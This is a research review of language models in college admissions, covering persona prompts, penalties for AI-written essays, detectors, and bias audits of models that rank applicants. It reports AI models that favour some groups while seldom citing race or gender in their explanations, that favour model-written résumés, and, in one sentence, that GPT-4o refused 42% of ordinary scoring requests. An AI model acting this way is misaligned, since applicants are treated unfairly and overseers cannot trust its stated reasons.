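The loss fell a lot, but accuracy hardly changed. As with temperature calibration, most of the improvement in loss came from the model's confidence matching its accuracy better. Even when given up to 21 of a person's earlier answers, the model was usually wrong about the next one.

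Spectrum Tuning also worked almost as well starting from an instruction-tuned model. Averaged over models and tasks, the divergence from the target distributions fell from 0.228 to 0.069, the same as when starting from a base model. This suggests that instruction training hides much of a model's range of outputs without destroying it.

Spectrum-tuned models generally do worse than instruction-tuned ones on standard tests of ability, and they often miss specific requirements such as "in five words", which would be a problem in an essay with a word limit. Sorensen and colleagues didn't test whether a demographic label brings longer writing closer to that group's own writing.

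Training a model to imitate people directly can restore variety but lower quality. When Kumar and colleagues trained OLMo-3 on human advice, its range of approaches returned to the human level. But where a person challenged the writer constructively, the model was harsh or cynical 57% to 68% of the time. Experienced advice-givers ranked these models above the ordinary instruction-tuned version only about a quarter of the time.

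Kumar and colleagues did better with a two-step method. They used human replies to select which approach the model should learn but let the model write the advice, then rewarded it for quality. Raters expected this version to help more in the long run than the original, though they also saw more potential for harm.

The model's internal activations contained more information about the approach a situation called for than its replies expressed, so part of the failure lay in turning that information into text. Altering the activations directly changed the mix of approaches but didn't reliably improve the advice. Weakening a default character is therefore probably not enough by itself.

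Training a model to play characters can make matters worse. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, a version of Llama 3.1 8B trained on literary characters covered 16% of the human areas, down from 47%, and chose the middle answer 84% of the time. Training on a group's own writing has worked better on single survey questions, but Williams and colleagues found that models trained this way can still get the relationships between answers wrong.

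### Experiments that could separate the explanations

The most direct test would repeat the admission essay comparison at every training stage of a model such as OLMo-3. A base model may not follow an instruction to write as someone, which is why Xiao and colleagues left base models out. Researchers could avoid this problem by showing every version the same real essays, each labeled with its author's background, and then supplying a new label. In a control condition, they would shuffle the labels. If correct labels brought the base model's essays closer to the named group than shuffled labels did, and this advantage disappeared after instruction training, the training would be the likely cause.

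Researchers could test whether the assistant character matters by keeping the demographic prompt fixed and pushing the model away from that character. They would need to compare this with making the output more random until it was equally varied. If pushing the model away from the character brought its answers closer to the group's than randomness did, the character would matter. If both worked equally well, a general loss of variety would be the better explanation.

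A comparison is missing between the language model and a statistical model trained on real people's answers, with both given exactly the same attributes from the label. The statistical model's accuracy on new people would estimate how well those attributes can predict answers. If the language model were just as accurate, it would need more information about the person to improve, but if it were much less accurate, it would need to use the existing attributes better.

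## What happened to applicants who submitted model-written essays

Admissions officers read an applicant's essay with the rest of her file and decide whether to admit her. They don't measure how closely it resembles essays by others in her group, so the voice of a model-written essay matters mainly through its effect on their decision.

In two studies of real applications, applicants whose essays looked model-written fared worse than others with similar records. But the researchers did not see what applicants had typed into a model, so neither study directly tests steering. An essay that looks model-written could have come from a bare request, a demographic prompt or an hour of back-and-forth.

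### Estimating a model's share of an essay

*The Digital Divide in Generative AI* (Lee, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 81,663 applications to a selective, engineering-focused American university from the 2019–20 to the 2023–24 admissions cycle. The research team included everyone who had run the matched comparison of real and generated essays. Nobody had recorded which applicants used a model, so the researchers estimated model use from the essays.

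Their method treats text as a mixture of human and generated writing. In an invented example, a word appears in 2% of human-written sentences and 12% of model-written ones. If it appears in 3% of the sentences in a new batch of essays, the best guess is that a model wrote a tenth of them, because 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 12% = 3%. Lee and colleagues extended this idea to the words of each essay. Their human reference text came from the four cycles before applicants could easily use ChatGPT. For the generated reference text, they asked GPT-4o to answer the same essay questions in the role of a high-school student applying to the university.

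The estimate for a single essay is rough, and the researchers warn that it can't identify individual users. Even before ChatGPT, when the true share was practically zero, the average estimate was 0.03 to 0.05.

In 2023–24, the average share was 0.102 for applicants with fee waivers and 0.080 for the others. Colleges waive the application fee for students who document financial need, so the researchers used the waiver as a proxy for lower socioeconomic status. The proxy is coarse because it groups families just above the cutoff with the richest.

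About 40% of applicants in each group had an estimated share of zero, so these averages don't mean that the typical applicant let a model write a tenth of her essay. The groups differed mainly among heavy users. The estimated share was above 0.13 for 22.7% of fee-waiver applicants and 18.7% of others.

The method used reference essays generated from a simple prompt, so an applicant who had steered a model well away from its usual voice would get a low estimate, no matter how much of the essay the model wrote. Any penalty found with this estimate therefore applies mostly to essays close to the model's default output.

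### An unequal penalty

To relate these shares to admission decisions, Lee and colleagues fitted a logistic regression to 17,654 applicants from the 2023–24 cycle:

log odds of admission = β₀ + β₁F + β₂s + β₃(F × s) + controls

F is 1 for an applicant with a fee waiver and 0 for anyone else, and s is the estimated model-written share. The controls include grades, test scores, sex, parents' education, type of school and honors. "Admission" here includes conditional offers and waitlist places.

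The product F × s, called an interaction term, allows the penalty to differ between the two groups. For applicants without a waiver, the product is zero, so each one-unit increase in s changes the log odds by β₂, which was −0.92. For applicants with a waiver, the change is β₂ + β₃, or −0.92 − 1.03 = −1.95.

If a model wrote the entire essay, s would be 1. The researchers' "high use" category begins at a share of 0.13. At that share, the odds of admission for applicants without a waiver are about 11% lower than for applicants with the same credentials and a share of zero (e^(−0.92 × 0.13) = 0.89). For applicants with a waiver, they are about 22% lower (e^(−1.95 × 0.13) = 0.78).

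The penalty is twice as large for fee-waiver applicants as for others in odds, but about the same in percentage points. In 2023–24, the admission rate was 12.3% for fee-waiver applicants and 26.3% for others. Lowering the odds by 22% reduces a 12.3% chance to about 9.8%, and lowering them by 11% reduces a 26.3% chance to about 24.0%, so both applicants lose a little over 2 percentage points. The fee-waiver applicant still has more reason to complain, because she loses a fifth of her chance of admission, while the other applicant loses less than a tenth.

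The difference between the groups is also uncertain (p = 0.023). At a share of 0.13, the confidence interval for the extra reduction in fee-waiver applicants' odds runs from 2% to 22%.

Fee-waiver applicants could show a steeper penalty partly because the penalty isn't linear. If officers treat everyone alike but notice only essays that are mostly model-written, the penalty would be close to zero at low shares of model-written text and rise steeply at high shares. A regression that assumes a constant slope would then find a steeper one in whichever group had more very heavy users. That group may be the fee-waiver applicants, whose estimated shares were more spread out.

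Lee and colleagues don't claim that AI use caused these rejections. Applicants who relied heavily on a model may have spent less time on their applications or had weaker recommendations, and the regression doesn't control for either. The 2023–24 cycle was also the first after the Supreme Court restricted the use of race in admissions, and students were still recovering from pandemic disruption.

In *AI in College Admissions Research*, Thacker (2026) reports that the gap in admission rates between richer and poorer applicants widened by 31% after ChatGPT's release. The gap grew from 10.7 points in the earlier cycles combined to 14.0 points in 2023–24. But when Lee and colleagues compared consecutive years with controls, the only significant widening came between the 2021–22 and 2022–23 cycles. They found no change the following year, when estimated AI use jumped. They think the earlier shift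 probably reflects the end of pandemic policies that had made test scores optional, so the wider gap isn't evidence of harm from AI.

### A master's program that banned AI

Isley and colleagues had fewer applications (7,462) but much more information about each one. The applications came from the 2020 to 2025 cycles of an American master's program in public policy that required five essays. From 2023, applicants had to attest that they hadn't used generative AI.

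The researchers ran the essays through the detector GPTZero and counted one as AI-written only if GPTZero gave it that label with high confidence. They repeated the analysis with looser settings and with another detector, Pangram. These are the shares of applicants with at least one flagged essay:

| | 2020–2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPTZero, "AI written", high confidence | 0.5–1.4% | 22% | 45% | 56% |
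| GPTZero, "AI written" or "mixed", any confidence | 4.7–6.8% | 43% | 66% | 76% |
| Pangram, "AI" | 0.2–0.5% | 17% | 35% | 46% |

Humans wrote almost all the essays from 2020 to 2022, so the first column shows how often each setting wrongly flags human writing. The main estimate for 2025, 56%, is probably low, because the strict setting doesn't count partial use and may miss some fully generated essays. International applicants were more likely to use AI than domestic applicants (69% versus 39%).

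To see whether the essays had improved, the researchers had a language model grade them on grammar, style, clarity, voice, response to the question, commitment to public service and leadership. They weighted these grades to match the ratings that five of the program's admissions officers gave a sample of essays. The combined score correlated at 0.70 with the officers' average ratings.

Essay quality rose sharply after ChatGPT's release, especially for international applicants. Most of the gain was in grammar, style and clarity. Some other qualities were already improving before ChatGPT, so AI's contribution to them is less clear.

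In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) randomly assigned undergraduates to write an analytical essay on an unfamiliar topic with or without AI. Access to AI changed the quality of the essays only slightly. However, a personal essay in a second language leaves more room for a model to correct errors.

### Comparing applicants with similar files

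In the 2023 and 2024 cycles, each AI-written essay was associated with a 7.7-percentage-point lower chance of admission before any adjustment. But applicants who used AI differed from the others in many ways, including nationality and age. The researchers excluded decisions from 2025 because the program had overhauled its admissions process after seeing their early results.

Isley and colleagues adjusted for these differences with a method called double machine learning. One algorithm predicts each applicant's chance of admission from nearly 400 other measures, including grades, work experience and the strength of her recommendations. Another uses the same measures to predict how many AI-written essays she submitted. Both make their predictions after training on other applicants, so they can't simply memorize her result. The researchers then check whether people who submitted more AI-written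 essays than predicted also did worse than predicted:

effect per essay = Σ (D − D̂)(Y − Ŷ) / Σ (D − D̂)²

D is the number of AI-written essays, Y is 1 for admission and 0 for rejection, and the hats mark predictions. Suppose that, based on their files, 200 applicants are each predicted to submit one AI-written essay and to have a 30% chance of admission. Of these, 100 submitted none and 32% of them got in, while the other 100 submitted two and 28% got in. Each AI-written essay above the predicted number is associated with an admission rate 2 percentage points below the predicted rate, so the estimated effect is −2 percentage points per essay.

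In the real data, the effect was −1.5 points per AI-written essay, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −2.7 to −0.3. Applicants who used AI submitted 2.32 such essays on average, for a total penalty of about 3.5 points.

Also adjusting for essay quality increased the penalty to 2.6 points per essay, or about 6 points for the average user. This makes sense if better writing helped these applicants while something else about the essays hurt them, because comparing essays of equal quality removes the benefit of better writing.

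The larger figure is harder to trust because using AI affects the essay's quality. An applicant who needed AI to reach a certain standard is probably a weaker writer than one who reached it alone, and some of that weakness may show elsewhere in her file in ways the measures don't capture. The 1.5-point estimate is also closer to the overall effect of submitting the essay on her chances, which is what an applicant would want to know.

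### How well people and detectors spot AI text

The program didn't screen essays with a detector, so officers could penalize AI use only if they noticed it themselves. Isley and colleagues tested whether they could by giving five officers 100 essays from real applications, half of them AI-written according to GPTZero. The officers rated each essay's quality and placed it on a six-point scale from "very likely human" to "very likely AI".

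Their accuracy, measured by AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), was 0.70. AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen AI essay gets a higher suspicion rating than a randomly chosen human one, counting ties as half. For example, if an officer rates two AI essays 5 and 3 and two human essays 4 and 2, the AI essay has the higher rating in three of the four pairs, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

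The officers did better than chance but made many mistakes. Of the essays they placed on the AI side of the scale, GPTZero classified about a third as something other than AI-written. The officers were also rarely sure that an essay was AI-written, choosing "very likely AI" in only 22 of 460 ratings.

Software does much better, and it separated real from generated essays almost perfectly in the matched comparison. But even a low error rate can harm many people when a college screens every applicant. GPTZero's strict setting flagged 0.8% of the master's applicants in the years before ChatGPT. At that rate, a college with 50,000 honest applicants would wrongly suspect 400 of them.

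Critics also worry that detectors mistake the work of non-native English speakers for AI text. Isley and colleagues tested this on essays from before ChatGPT and found no sign that GPTZero falsely flagged international applicants' essays more often than other applicants' essays. This is reassuring, but it covers only one detector and one group of fairly accomplished writers.

Spies, Ratts and Hagemann (2026), in *Estimating the Prevalence of Generative AI Use in Medical School Application Essays*, recommend against using detectors on individual applicants. They point out that text a person has edited is harder to classify, and that applicants who can pay for newer models may be harder to catch.

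### Why these essays might do worse

Some of the penalty could come from unmeasured differences between applicants. In the master's program, adjusting for the contents of the file removed four-fifths of the raw gap, so differences between applicants clearly matter. But the researchers had all the materials the officers saw, so any remaining difference must be something the officers noticed in the file that the 400 measures missed, such as the tone of a letter. Lee and colleagues had only about ten controls and no recommendation letters, so unmeasured differences could account for much more of their result.

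Generic writing is another plausible cause of the penalty, but it doesn't seem to be the only one. In a survey by the test-preparation company Kaplan (2025), admissions officers at 220 American colleges complained that AI can strip an essay of its personal touch. But in the master's program, the penalty increased after adjusting for quality. If generic writing were the whole explanation, the adjustment should have reduced the penalty, because the quality score includes voice.

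This evidence against generic writing is weaker than it seems, because the language model graded each essay alone and couldn't detect the repetition across essays that Moon and colleagues found. An officer who reads hundreds of applications can tire of a story that would impress someone reading it for the first time.

The evidence that suspicion affects ratings is more direct. After Isley and colleagues adjusted for an essay's quality and for whether GPTZero considered it AI-written, quality ratings were about 0.12 points lower on a six-point scale for each step up the officers' suspicion scale. The difference between "very likely human" and "very likely AI" was about 0.6 points. Whether the essay was actually AI-written made no significant difference. A human writer whose essay arouses suspicion may therefore be marked down as much as someone who used a model.

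According to Thacker, the nonprofit foundry10 found that readers' ratings of an applicant's authenticity fell from 3.98 to 3.09 out of 5 when they learned that she had used ChatGPT. Spies and colleagues cite a study in which readers couldn't tell generated medical school essays from human ones and scored the generated ones slightly higher. So readers don't necessarily dislike generated text unless they believe a model wrote it.

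Officers may suspect an essay because it sounds generic, so suspicion and generic writing are hard to separate. Being asked about AI after every essay may also have made the officers more suspicious than usual. Some of them may have seen using AI as dishonest because the program had banned it. A program that permits AI might penalize the same essays less.

The best test would give admissions officers the same file with either a human or a model-written essay, assigned at random, and ask only for an admission decision. Lee and colleagues propose a similar audit. Random assignment would rule out differences between applicants as an explanation for the results, and varying the stated rules on AI would show how much the ban affects decisions.

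The penalty may not exist everywhere. Spies and colleagues analyzed 815 applicants to an American medical school in the 2023–24 cycle, when the national application service prohibited AI-written essays. They found no significant link between GPTZero's scores and either interviews or acceptances, but the results are too imprecise to rule out a penalty. Compared with applicants whose essays were scored as certainly not human-written, those whose essays were scored as certainly human-written could have had anywhere from 13% lower odds of an interview to three times the odds.

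It is also unclear why poorer applicants would face a larger penalty. Lee and colleagues suggest that these applicants may use simpler prompts and leave more of the model's usual style in the text, or that officers may distrust polished prose when it doesn't match the rest of a file. GradPilot, the essay-review company that published Thacker's post, reports that the penalty in the foundry10 experiment was the same for all applicants. If readers penalize all applicants equally once they know about AI use, any unequal treatment probably comes from suspecting some applicants more often than others.

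### Better prose that sounds less like the group

The improvement in essay quality is consistent with the finding that models write poorly in the voice of particular groups. A quality score applies the same standard to every essay, whoever wrote it, so it doesn't measure how closely an essay resembles a group's own writing.

Grammar is the simplest example. In the scoring system that Isley and colleagues used, an essay with at most one surface error gets five points for grammar, and one with eleven or more gets one point. Suppose a group's essays average six errors. If a model removes every error from an applicant's draft, her score rises and her essay becomes less typical of the group.

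Few applicants want a model to reproduce their group's spelling mistakes, so low fidelity does them no harm in this respect. The loss is more serious when a model replaces the details and turns of phrase that distinguish an applicant from everyone else, and better grammar can't make up for it.

Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in word length. In 2020, fee-waiver applicants used shorter words on average than other applicants, but by 2024 the two groups had converged. Among applicants with some estimated AI use, words averaged 4.72 letters for those with waivers and 4.71 for those without. Longer words can make an essay seem more sophisticated, but they also make it less like the essays that earlier fee-waiver applicants wrote. Coaching and shared preparation materials may also have contributed to the change.

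These studies don't show what would happen to an applicant who steered a model successfully. If her essay escaped both the detector and the officers' suspicion, the studies would count her as someone who didn't use AI. If many such applicants exist and do well, the studies have measured only the disadvantage of using a model badly.

### Rules on applicants' use of AI

Essays matter at only some colleges. Bloem, Edwards and colleagues (2026) report in *Policy and Practice in U.S. College Admissions* that 44% of colleges surveyed by the College Board, which runs the SAT, required one. Highly selective colleges tend to give most parts of an application more weight than other colleges do.

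Most colleges in the Kaplan survey, conducted in July and August 2025, had no official policy on applicants' use of AI:

| Use of AI | Allowed | Banned | No policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the essay | 2% | 30% | 68% |
| Brainstorming ideas | 27% | 4% | 69% |
| Feedback on the applicant's own draft | 21% | 5% | 73% |

A college without its own AI policy may still accept applications through the Common Application, whose fraud policy, as quoted by Brown University, forbids applicants to present as their own "the substantive content or output of an artificial intelligence platform, technology, or algorithm". Notre Dame has adopted the same policy and warns that it may revoke an offer or expel a student for submitting AI-written material. However, the Common Application checks individual essays only when someone reports suspected fraud, according to The Hechinger Report.

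Other rules are looser or harder to interpret. Fortune (2025) reports that many colleges ask students to certify that they haven't used AI "unethically", leaving applicants to work out what that means. Arizona State University's law school has allowed AI since 2023 if applicants disclose it and certify their essays, according to Bloomberg Tax. The national service for medical school applications banned AI-written essays for 2023–24 but permitted AI in its 2025 application, as long as the final essay truly reflects the applicant's own work and experiences.

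Duke University stopped giving essays a numerical rating because it no longer considered them an accurate reflection of writing ability, though its staff still read them to learn about the applicant (Zahra, 2024). This seems a sensible response to better grammar, but it doesn't solve the problem of a model's generic voice.

Applicants also get uneven guidance about AI. Public high schools with more students eligible for free or reduced-price lunches are less likely to have AI policies, according to the College Board. In *AI Literacy and the New Admissions Disadvantage*, Anderson (2026), who teaches writing to first-generation, low-income applicants, calls on admission offices to disclose how they detect AI and what they do when they suspect it.

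## Audits of models that select or rank applicants

A college can also use a model to judge applications. The prompt then states what the college values, how selective it is and which factors must not affect the decision, rather than describing a person. As with persona prompts, these instructions can change the model's decisions without bringing them closer to the ones the college intends.

### Admission decisions on invented applicants

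In *'Rich Dad, Poor Lad'*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2025) had four small open models decide on 30,000 invented applicants. Each profile listed grades, SAT score, numbers of activities, leadership roles and awards, type of high school, ZIP code, and whether the applicant had a fee waiver or was a first-generation student. The profiles had no essays or recommendations. The researchers matched the details to published statistics, so richer applicants tended to have better scores and more activities.

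The prompt told the model to act as an admissions committee member at one of 60 real American institutions. In the fast version, the model answered only "admit" or "reject". In the reasoned version, it wrote an explanation of up to five sentences before deciding.

The models differed widely in how selective they were. At institutions that accept under 15% of applicants, Mistral admitted at least 40%. Llama 3.1 rejected nearly everyone in the fast version but admitted plausible shares in the reasoned one. At institutions that accept 30% to 50%, Gemma 2 admitted 74.2% when the prompt gave only that range, and 33.3% when it gave the exact rate. Stating the exact rate in the prompt can therefore bring some models close to it. But this is an odd instruction for a model that assesses one applicant at a time, because an acceptance rate depends on the whole pool.

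All the models favored fee-waiver and first-generation applicants over others with similar academic records. In Qwen 2's fast decisions, being a first-generation student multiplied the odds of admission by 10.3, which would raise a 10% chance to 53%. Moving up one fifth in the academic ranking multiplied the odds by only 2.45. First-generation status was therefore worth ln 10.3 / ln 2.45 = 2.6 academic steps, more than the distance from the middle fifth to the top. The same calculation for the other models and prompts gives:

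| Value of first-generation status, in academic steps | Fast, range given | Fast, exact rate given | Reasoned, range given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 | 0.6 | 1.1 | 0.3 |
| Mistral | 1.6 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Qwen 2 | 2.6 | 1.9 | 2.7 |

A college that switched from Gemma to Qwen would change its admissions policy even if it kept the same prompt. Adding the exact acceptance rate to the prompt nearly doubled the weight of first-generation status in Gemma and reduced it in Qwen, although the rate has nothing to do with family background.

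Nghiem and colleagues conclude that asking for explanations amplified the preference for poorer applicants. Their odds ratios support this if the preference is measured in academic steps. The combined advantage of a first-generation applicant with a fee waiver rose from 1.4 to 1.6 steps in Gemma, from 2.3 to 3.9 in Mistral and from 3.3 to 3.7 in Qwen. It rose even though the odds ratio for first-generation status fell in all three models, because a fee waiver counted for more in Gemma and Qwen and academic performance counted for less in Mistral and Qwen.

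Asking for an explanation also reversed individual decisions, and in most of the models it did so more often for poorer applicants. A college that asked for explanations just to keep better records would therefore change the decision for some applicants.

The researchers used GPT-4o-mini to label the factors cited in 60,000 of the explanations. By its labels, 84% of the explanations for first-generation applicants counted that status in their favor, and 46% of the explanations for other applicants counted the lack of it against them. Under holistic review, readers can credit applicants for overcoming obstacles, but they aren't instructed to mark applicants down for having a parent with a degree.

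Naming an institution did little to make the models reproduce that institution's pattern. Across 47 institutions, the correlation between the models' figures for first-generation admissions and the real share of first-generation students was only 0.2 to 0.5. The comparison is loose because it is between invented applicants and enrolled students. The models had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, and larger ones might do better.

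### Instructions not to discriminate

Telling a model to ignore race and gender seems simpler than describing a whole admissions policy, and early results were encouraging. *Evaluating and Mitigating Discrimination in Language Model Decisions* (Tamkin, Askell and colleagues, 2023) tested Anthropic's Claude 2.0 on 70 yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to offer someone a job or a loan. Each came with a paragraph about a person, in which the researchers varied only age, race and gender. They measured the change in the log odds of "yes" relative to a 60-year-old white man. Without special instructions, the model favored women, non-binary people and people who weren't white, and disfavored older people.

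Adding a few sentences to the prompt removed most of these differences. One addition was a statement that discrimination was illegal. Another was an explanation that the personal details were included because of a technical quirk, with a request to imagine a profile without them. The average difference fell to about 0.15 in log odds, enough to turn a 50% chance into 54%. The decisions still correlated at about 0.92 with the original ones, so the differences didn't shrink simply because the model gave everyone the same answer.

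Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, showed that such success can be fragile. They gave models résumés of IT workers and changed the names and pronouns to suggest that the candidate was Black or White, male or female. They tested four anti-bias instructions, including one from Tamkin and colleagues. In a bare prompt, the instructions worked, and the gaps between groups were close to zero.

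The researchers then added the company's name, the job's location and text from its careers page to the prompt. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash recommended interviews for Black candidates 6 to 9 percentage points more often than for White candidates with the same résumé. Women also gained an advantage over men, but it was generally smaller. Asking for brief reasoning removed the racial gap, but the gap returned when the prompt told the models to accept only the top 10%. Deleting Meta's language about diversity made little difference.

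The two studies used different models and different kinds of text, but that can't fully explain why they disagree, since Karvonen and Marks reproduced the earlier success before adding the company details. Part of the reason is probably that the four open models accepted 86% to 95% of candidates with the bare prompt, which left little room for a gap. (Tamkin and colleagues used log odds partly to avoid this problem.) Mistral Small's racial gap was 2 points when it accepted 87% of candidates and 11 points when it accepted 40%. If the preference had stayed constant in log odds, the gap would have grown only to about 4 points. The realistic prompt therefore seems to have made the preference stronger as well as easier to see.

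In a test of newer models, an instruction to ignore gender also helped little. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, Hoffstedde, Hirota and colleagues (2026) had five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, score 60 résumés in the standard Japanese format under male and female names. Résumés with female names scored 0.16 points higher on a ten-point scale. Telling the models to completely disregard name and gender reduced the gap to 0.14, a change that could easily be due to chance. The researchers tried only one wording, and the gap was small to begin with, so other instructions might still work.

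Removing the names nearly eliminated the gap because it made the male and female versions identical. More surprisingly, identical versions got different scores in 17% of comparisons, even at the setting that should make a model's answers repeatable. GPT-4o also refused 42% of the requests in which a placeholder replaced the name.

Removing names helps less when other details indicate the applicant's demographic group. In Karvonen and Marks's tests, mentioning membership in a historically Black college's alumni network was enough to produce a racial gap. An admission essay usually reveals far more about its writer's background, which is partly why colleges ask for one.

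Karvonen and Marks had more success changing the open models' internal activations. They found the directions that separated Black from White and male from female candidates, then moved every candidate's activations to the midpoint. This kept the gaps below 2.5 points in every setting. But in the realistic setting it also raised Gemma 3 12B's acceptance rate from 53.5% to 67%, so a method that treats groups more equally can still change the standard for everyone. The method also requires access to the model's weights, which most colleges using a commercial model won't have.

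### Smaller gaps in newer models

An anti-bias instruction matters less if the model has little bias to begin with. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) tested 14 models released up to April 2026 without any such instruction. The models were given pairs of fictional candidates who differed only in name and asked whether each should get a phone interview for a real job posting. GPT-3.5, from 2023, answered yes 2.1 percentage points more often for candidates with White-sounding names than for those with Black-sounding names, close to the 1.6-point gap economists had found among large American employers. None of the 13 newer models significantly favored White-sounding names, and nine favored Black-sounding ones, by 0.4 to 3.0 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender.

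These prompts named the firm and the job but included no culture text and no demand to be selective, so the results don't show that the newer models would pass the harder test that includes both. An average gap can also hide many changed decisions. Changing the name reversed Llama 3.1 8B's decision in 15% of pairs, but most of the reversals cancelled out, leaving a net gap of 3 points.

Gaps also appear in simulated admissions. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on 1,500 synthetic university applications, including personal statements, and had them reason before deciding. Four models favored minority applicants by 2.6 to 5.8 points, and three favored women by 2.6 to 6 points, but they seldom cited race or gender as a reason. An admissions office therefore can't rule out bias by reading a model's explanations. Grok 4.1 Fast had no hidden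 biases of this kind in admissions, largely because it discussed applicants' demographics openly.

The direction of a bias can depend on what the model is asked to produce. In most recent studies of interview decisions, women have the advantage. But in *Before a Human Reads the Name* (Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues, 2026), five mostly older models estimated salaries for 2,484 résumés, and their estimates averaged 1% to 2.8% higher for the male versions. Much of this gap came from added descriptions such as "decisive" for men and "empathetic" for women. With identical descriptions, a male name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models acting as a regular recruiter, but in only one of four acting as a senior hiring expert. The persona an employer gives the model can therefore affect the result, even if the employer chose it only to make the prompt sound professional.

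### When applicants and selectors use the same model

Admissions officers tend to mark down essays that they suspect a model wrote, but models may favor model-written text. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) took 2,245 résumés that people had written before generative AI was common. They had seven models write new versions of each, then tested which versions the models preferred as evaluators. After controlling for quality, they found that the major models had a bias of 67% to 82% toward their own versions over the human ones.

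The researchers then simulated hiring in 24 occupations. Applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants with human-written résumés. The gap was largest in business fields such as sales and accounting.

"Self-preference" may be an imprecise name for this. DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own versions to those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. But those two models showed no consistent preference for their own versions over other models', so they may simply favor model-written prose. If so, an applicant would benefit from using any good model and wouldn't have to guess which one the employer uses.

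The researchers reduced the bias by telling models to ignore where a résumé came from, or by taking a majority vote that included smaller models. The reductions ranged from 17% to 63%, so more than a third of the bias remained even in the best case.

The preference may be weaker or stronger for essays, where style and content are harder to separate. If it exists there, and a college uses a model to sort applications but has officers make the final choice, an essay polished by a model could help an applicant reach an officer, who might then reject her because of the polish.

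### Legal duties

The EU's AI Act classes many selection systems as high-risk. Its Annex III covers uses such as hiring and education, according to HaystackID's *Council clears the AI Act rewrite as the enforcement clock keeps ticking*. Gao and colleagues note that recruitment systems will need conformity assessments and ongoing monitoring. These duties will apply from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026 (Orrick, *EU AI Act Update*, 2026). The law that postponed them took effect on 27 July 2026 (Lewis Silkin, *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today*, 2026). That law also gives organizations a broader legal basis for processing some personal data to detect bias, which should make it easier to compare results by group.

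New York City requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. In June 2026, a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software to many large employers, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black, female and older applicants.

### A test before deployment

A model's decisions can change with the acceptance rate in the prompt, the reviewer's persona or the request for an explanation, so a college should test the exact combination of model, prompt and answer format that it plans to use. The test should use real past applications, with essays and recommendations, and be as selective as the college is. Instead of giving the model an acceptance rate, the college could have it score every file and then fill its places with the highest scorers. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) found that scores generally separated stronger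 from weaker qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. When models compared two résumés directly, the order of presentation affected the choice.

To compare groups, the college could make pairs of files that differ only in a name or in the parents' education, then measure the average gap and count the reversed decisions. If changing the name reverses 6% of decisions, the college needs about 1,200 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 2 percentage points, and about 4,700 for a gap of 1 point. Essays complicate this method because a new name may not fit, for example, an essay about the writer's grandmother in Oaxaca. For those files, the college could check whether the model's scores differ from officers' scores more for some groups than for others.

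To test stability, the college should run some files twice unchanged, then reword the prompt, reorder the files, and replace some essays with model-polished versions that tell the same story. It should repeat these checks whenever the provider updates the model. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (2026) measured accuracy and stability separately and found that neither guarantees the other. For example, simple word-matching programs rarely changed their decisions when only a résumé's presentation changed, but they were less accurate than the best language model.

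The hardest part is comparing the model with the institution's standard. Past decisions are a poor guide by themselves, because they include mistakes and reflect rules that may have changed. The college could instead have several officers independently score a sample of files and mark which pairs of applicants they consider equally strong. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) found that many models didn't consistently choose the better-qualified candidate and didn't reliably decline to choose between equally qualified ones. The test should therefore include pairs in which one applicant is stronger and pairs in which the two are equal.

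The college should also convert the model's preferences into academic steps, as in the table, and ask its admissions committee whether first-generation status should count for 0.3 steps or 2.8. Finally, it should compare how often the model agrees with an officer and how often two officers agree with each other. If officers agree with each other no more often than with the model, the college may not have a settled standard to put in the prompt.
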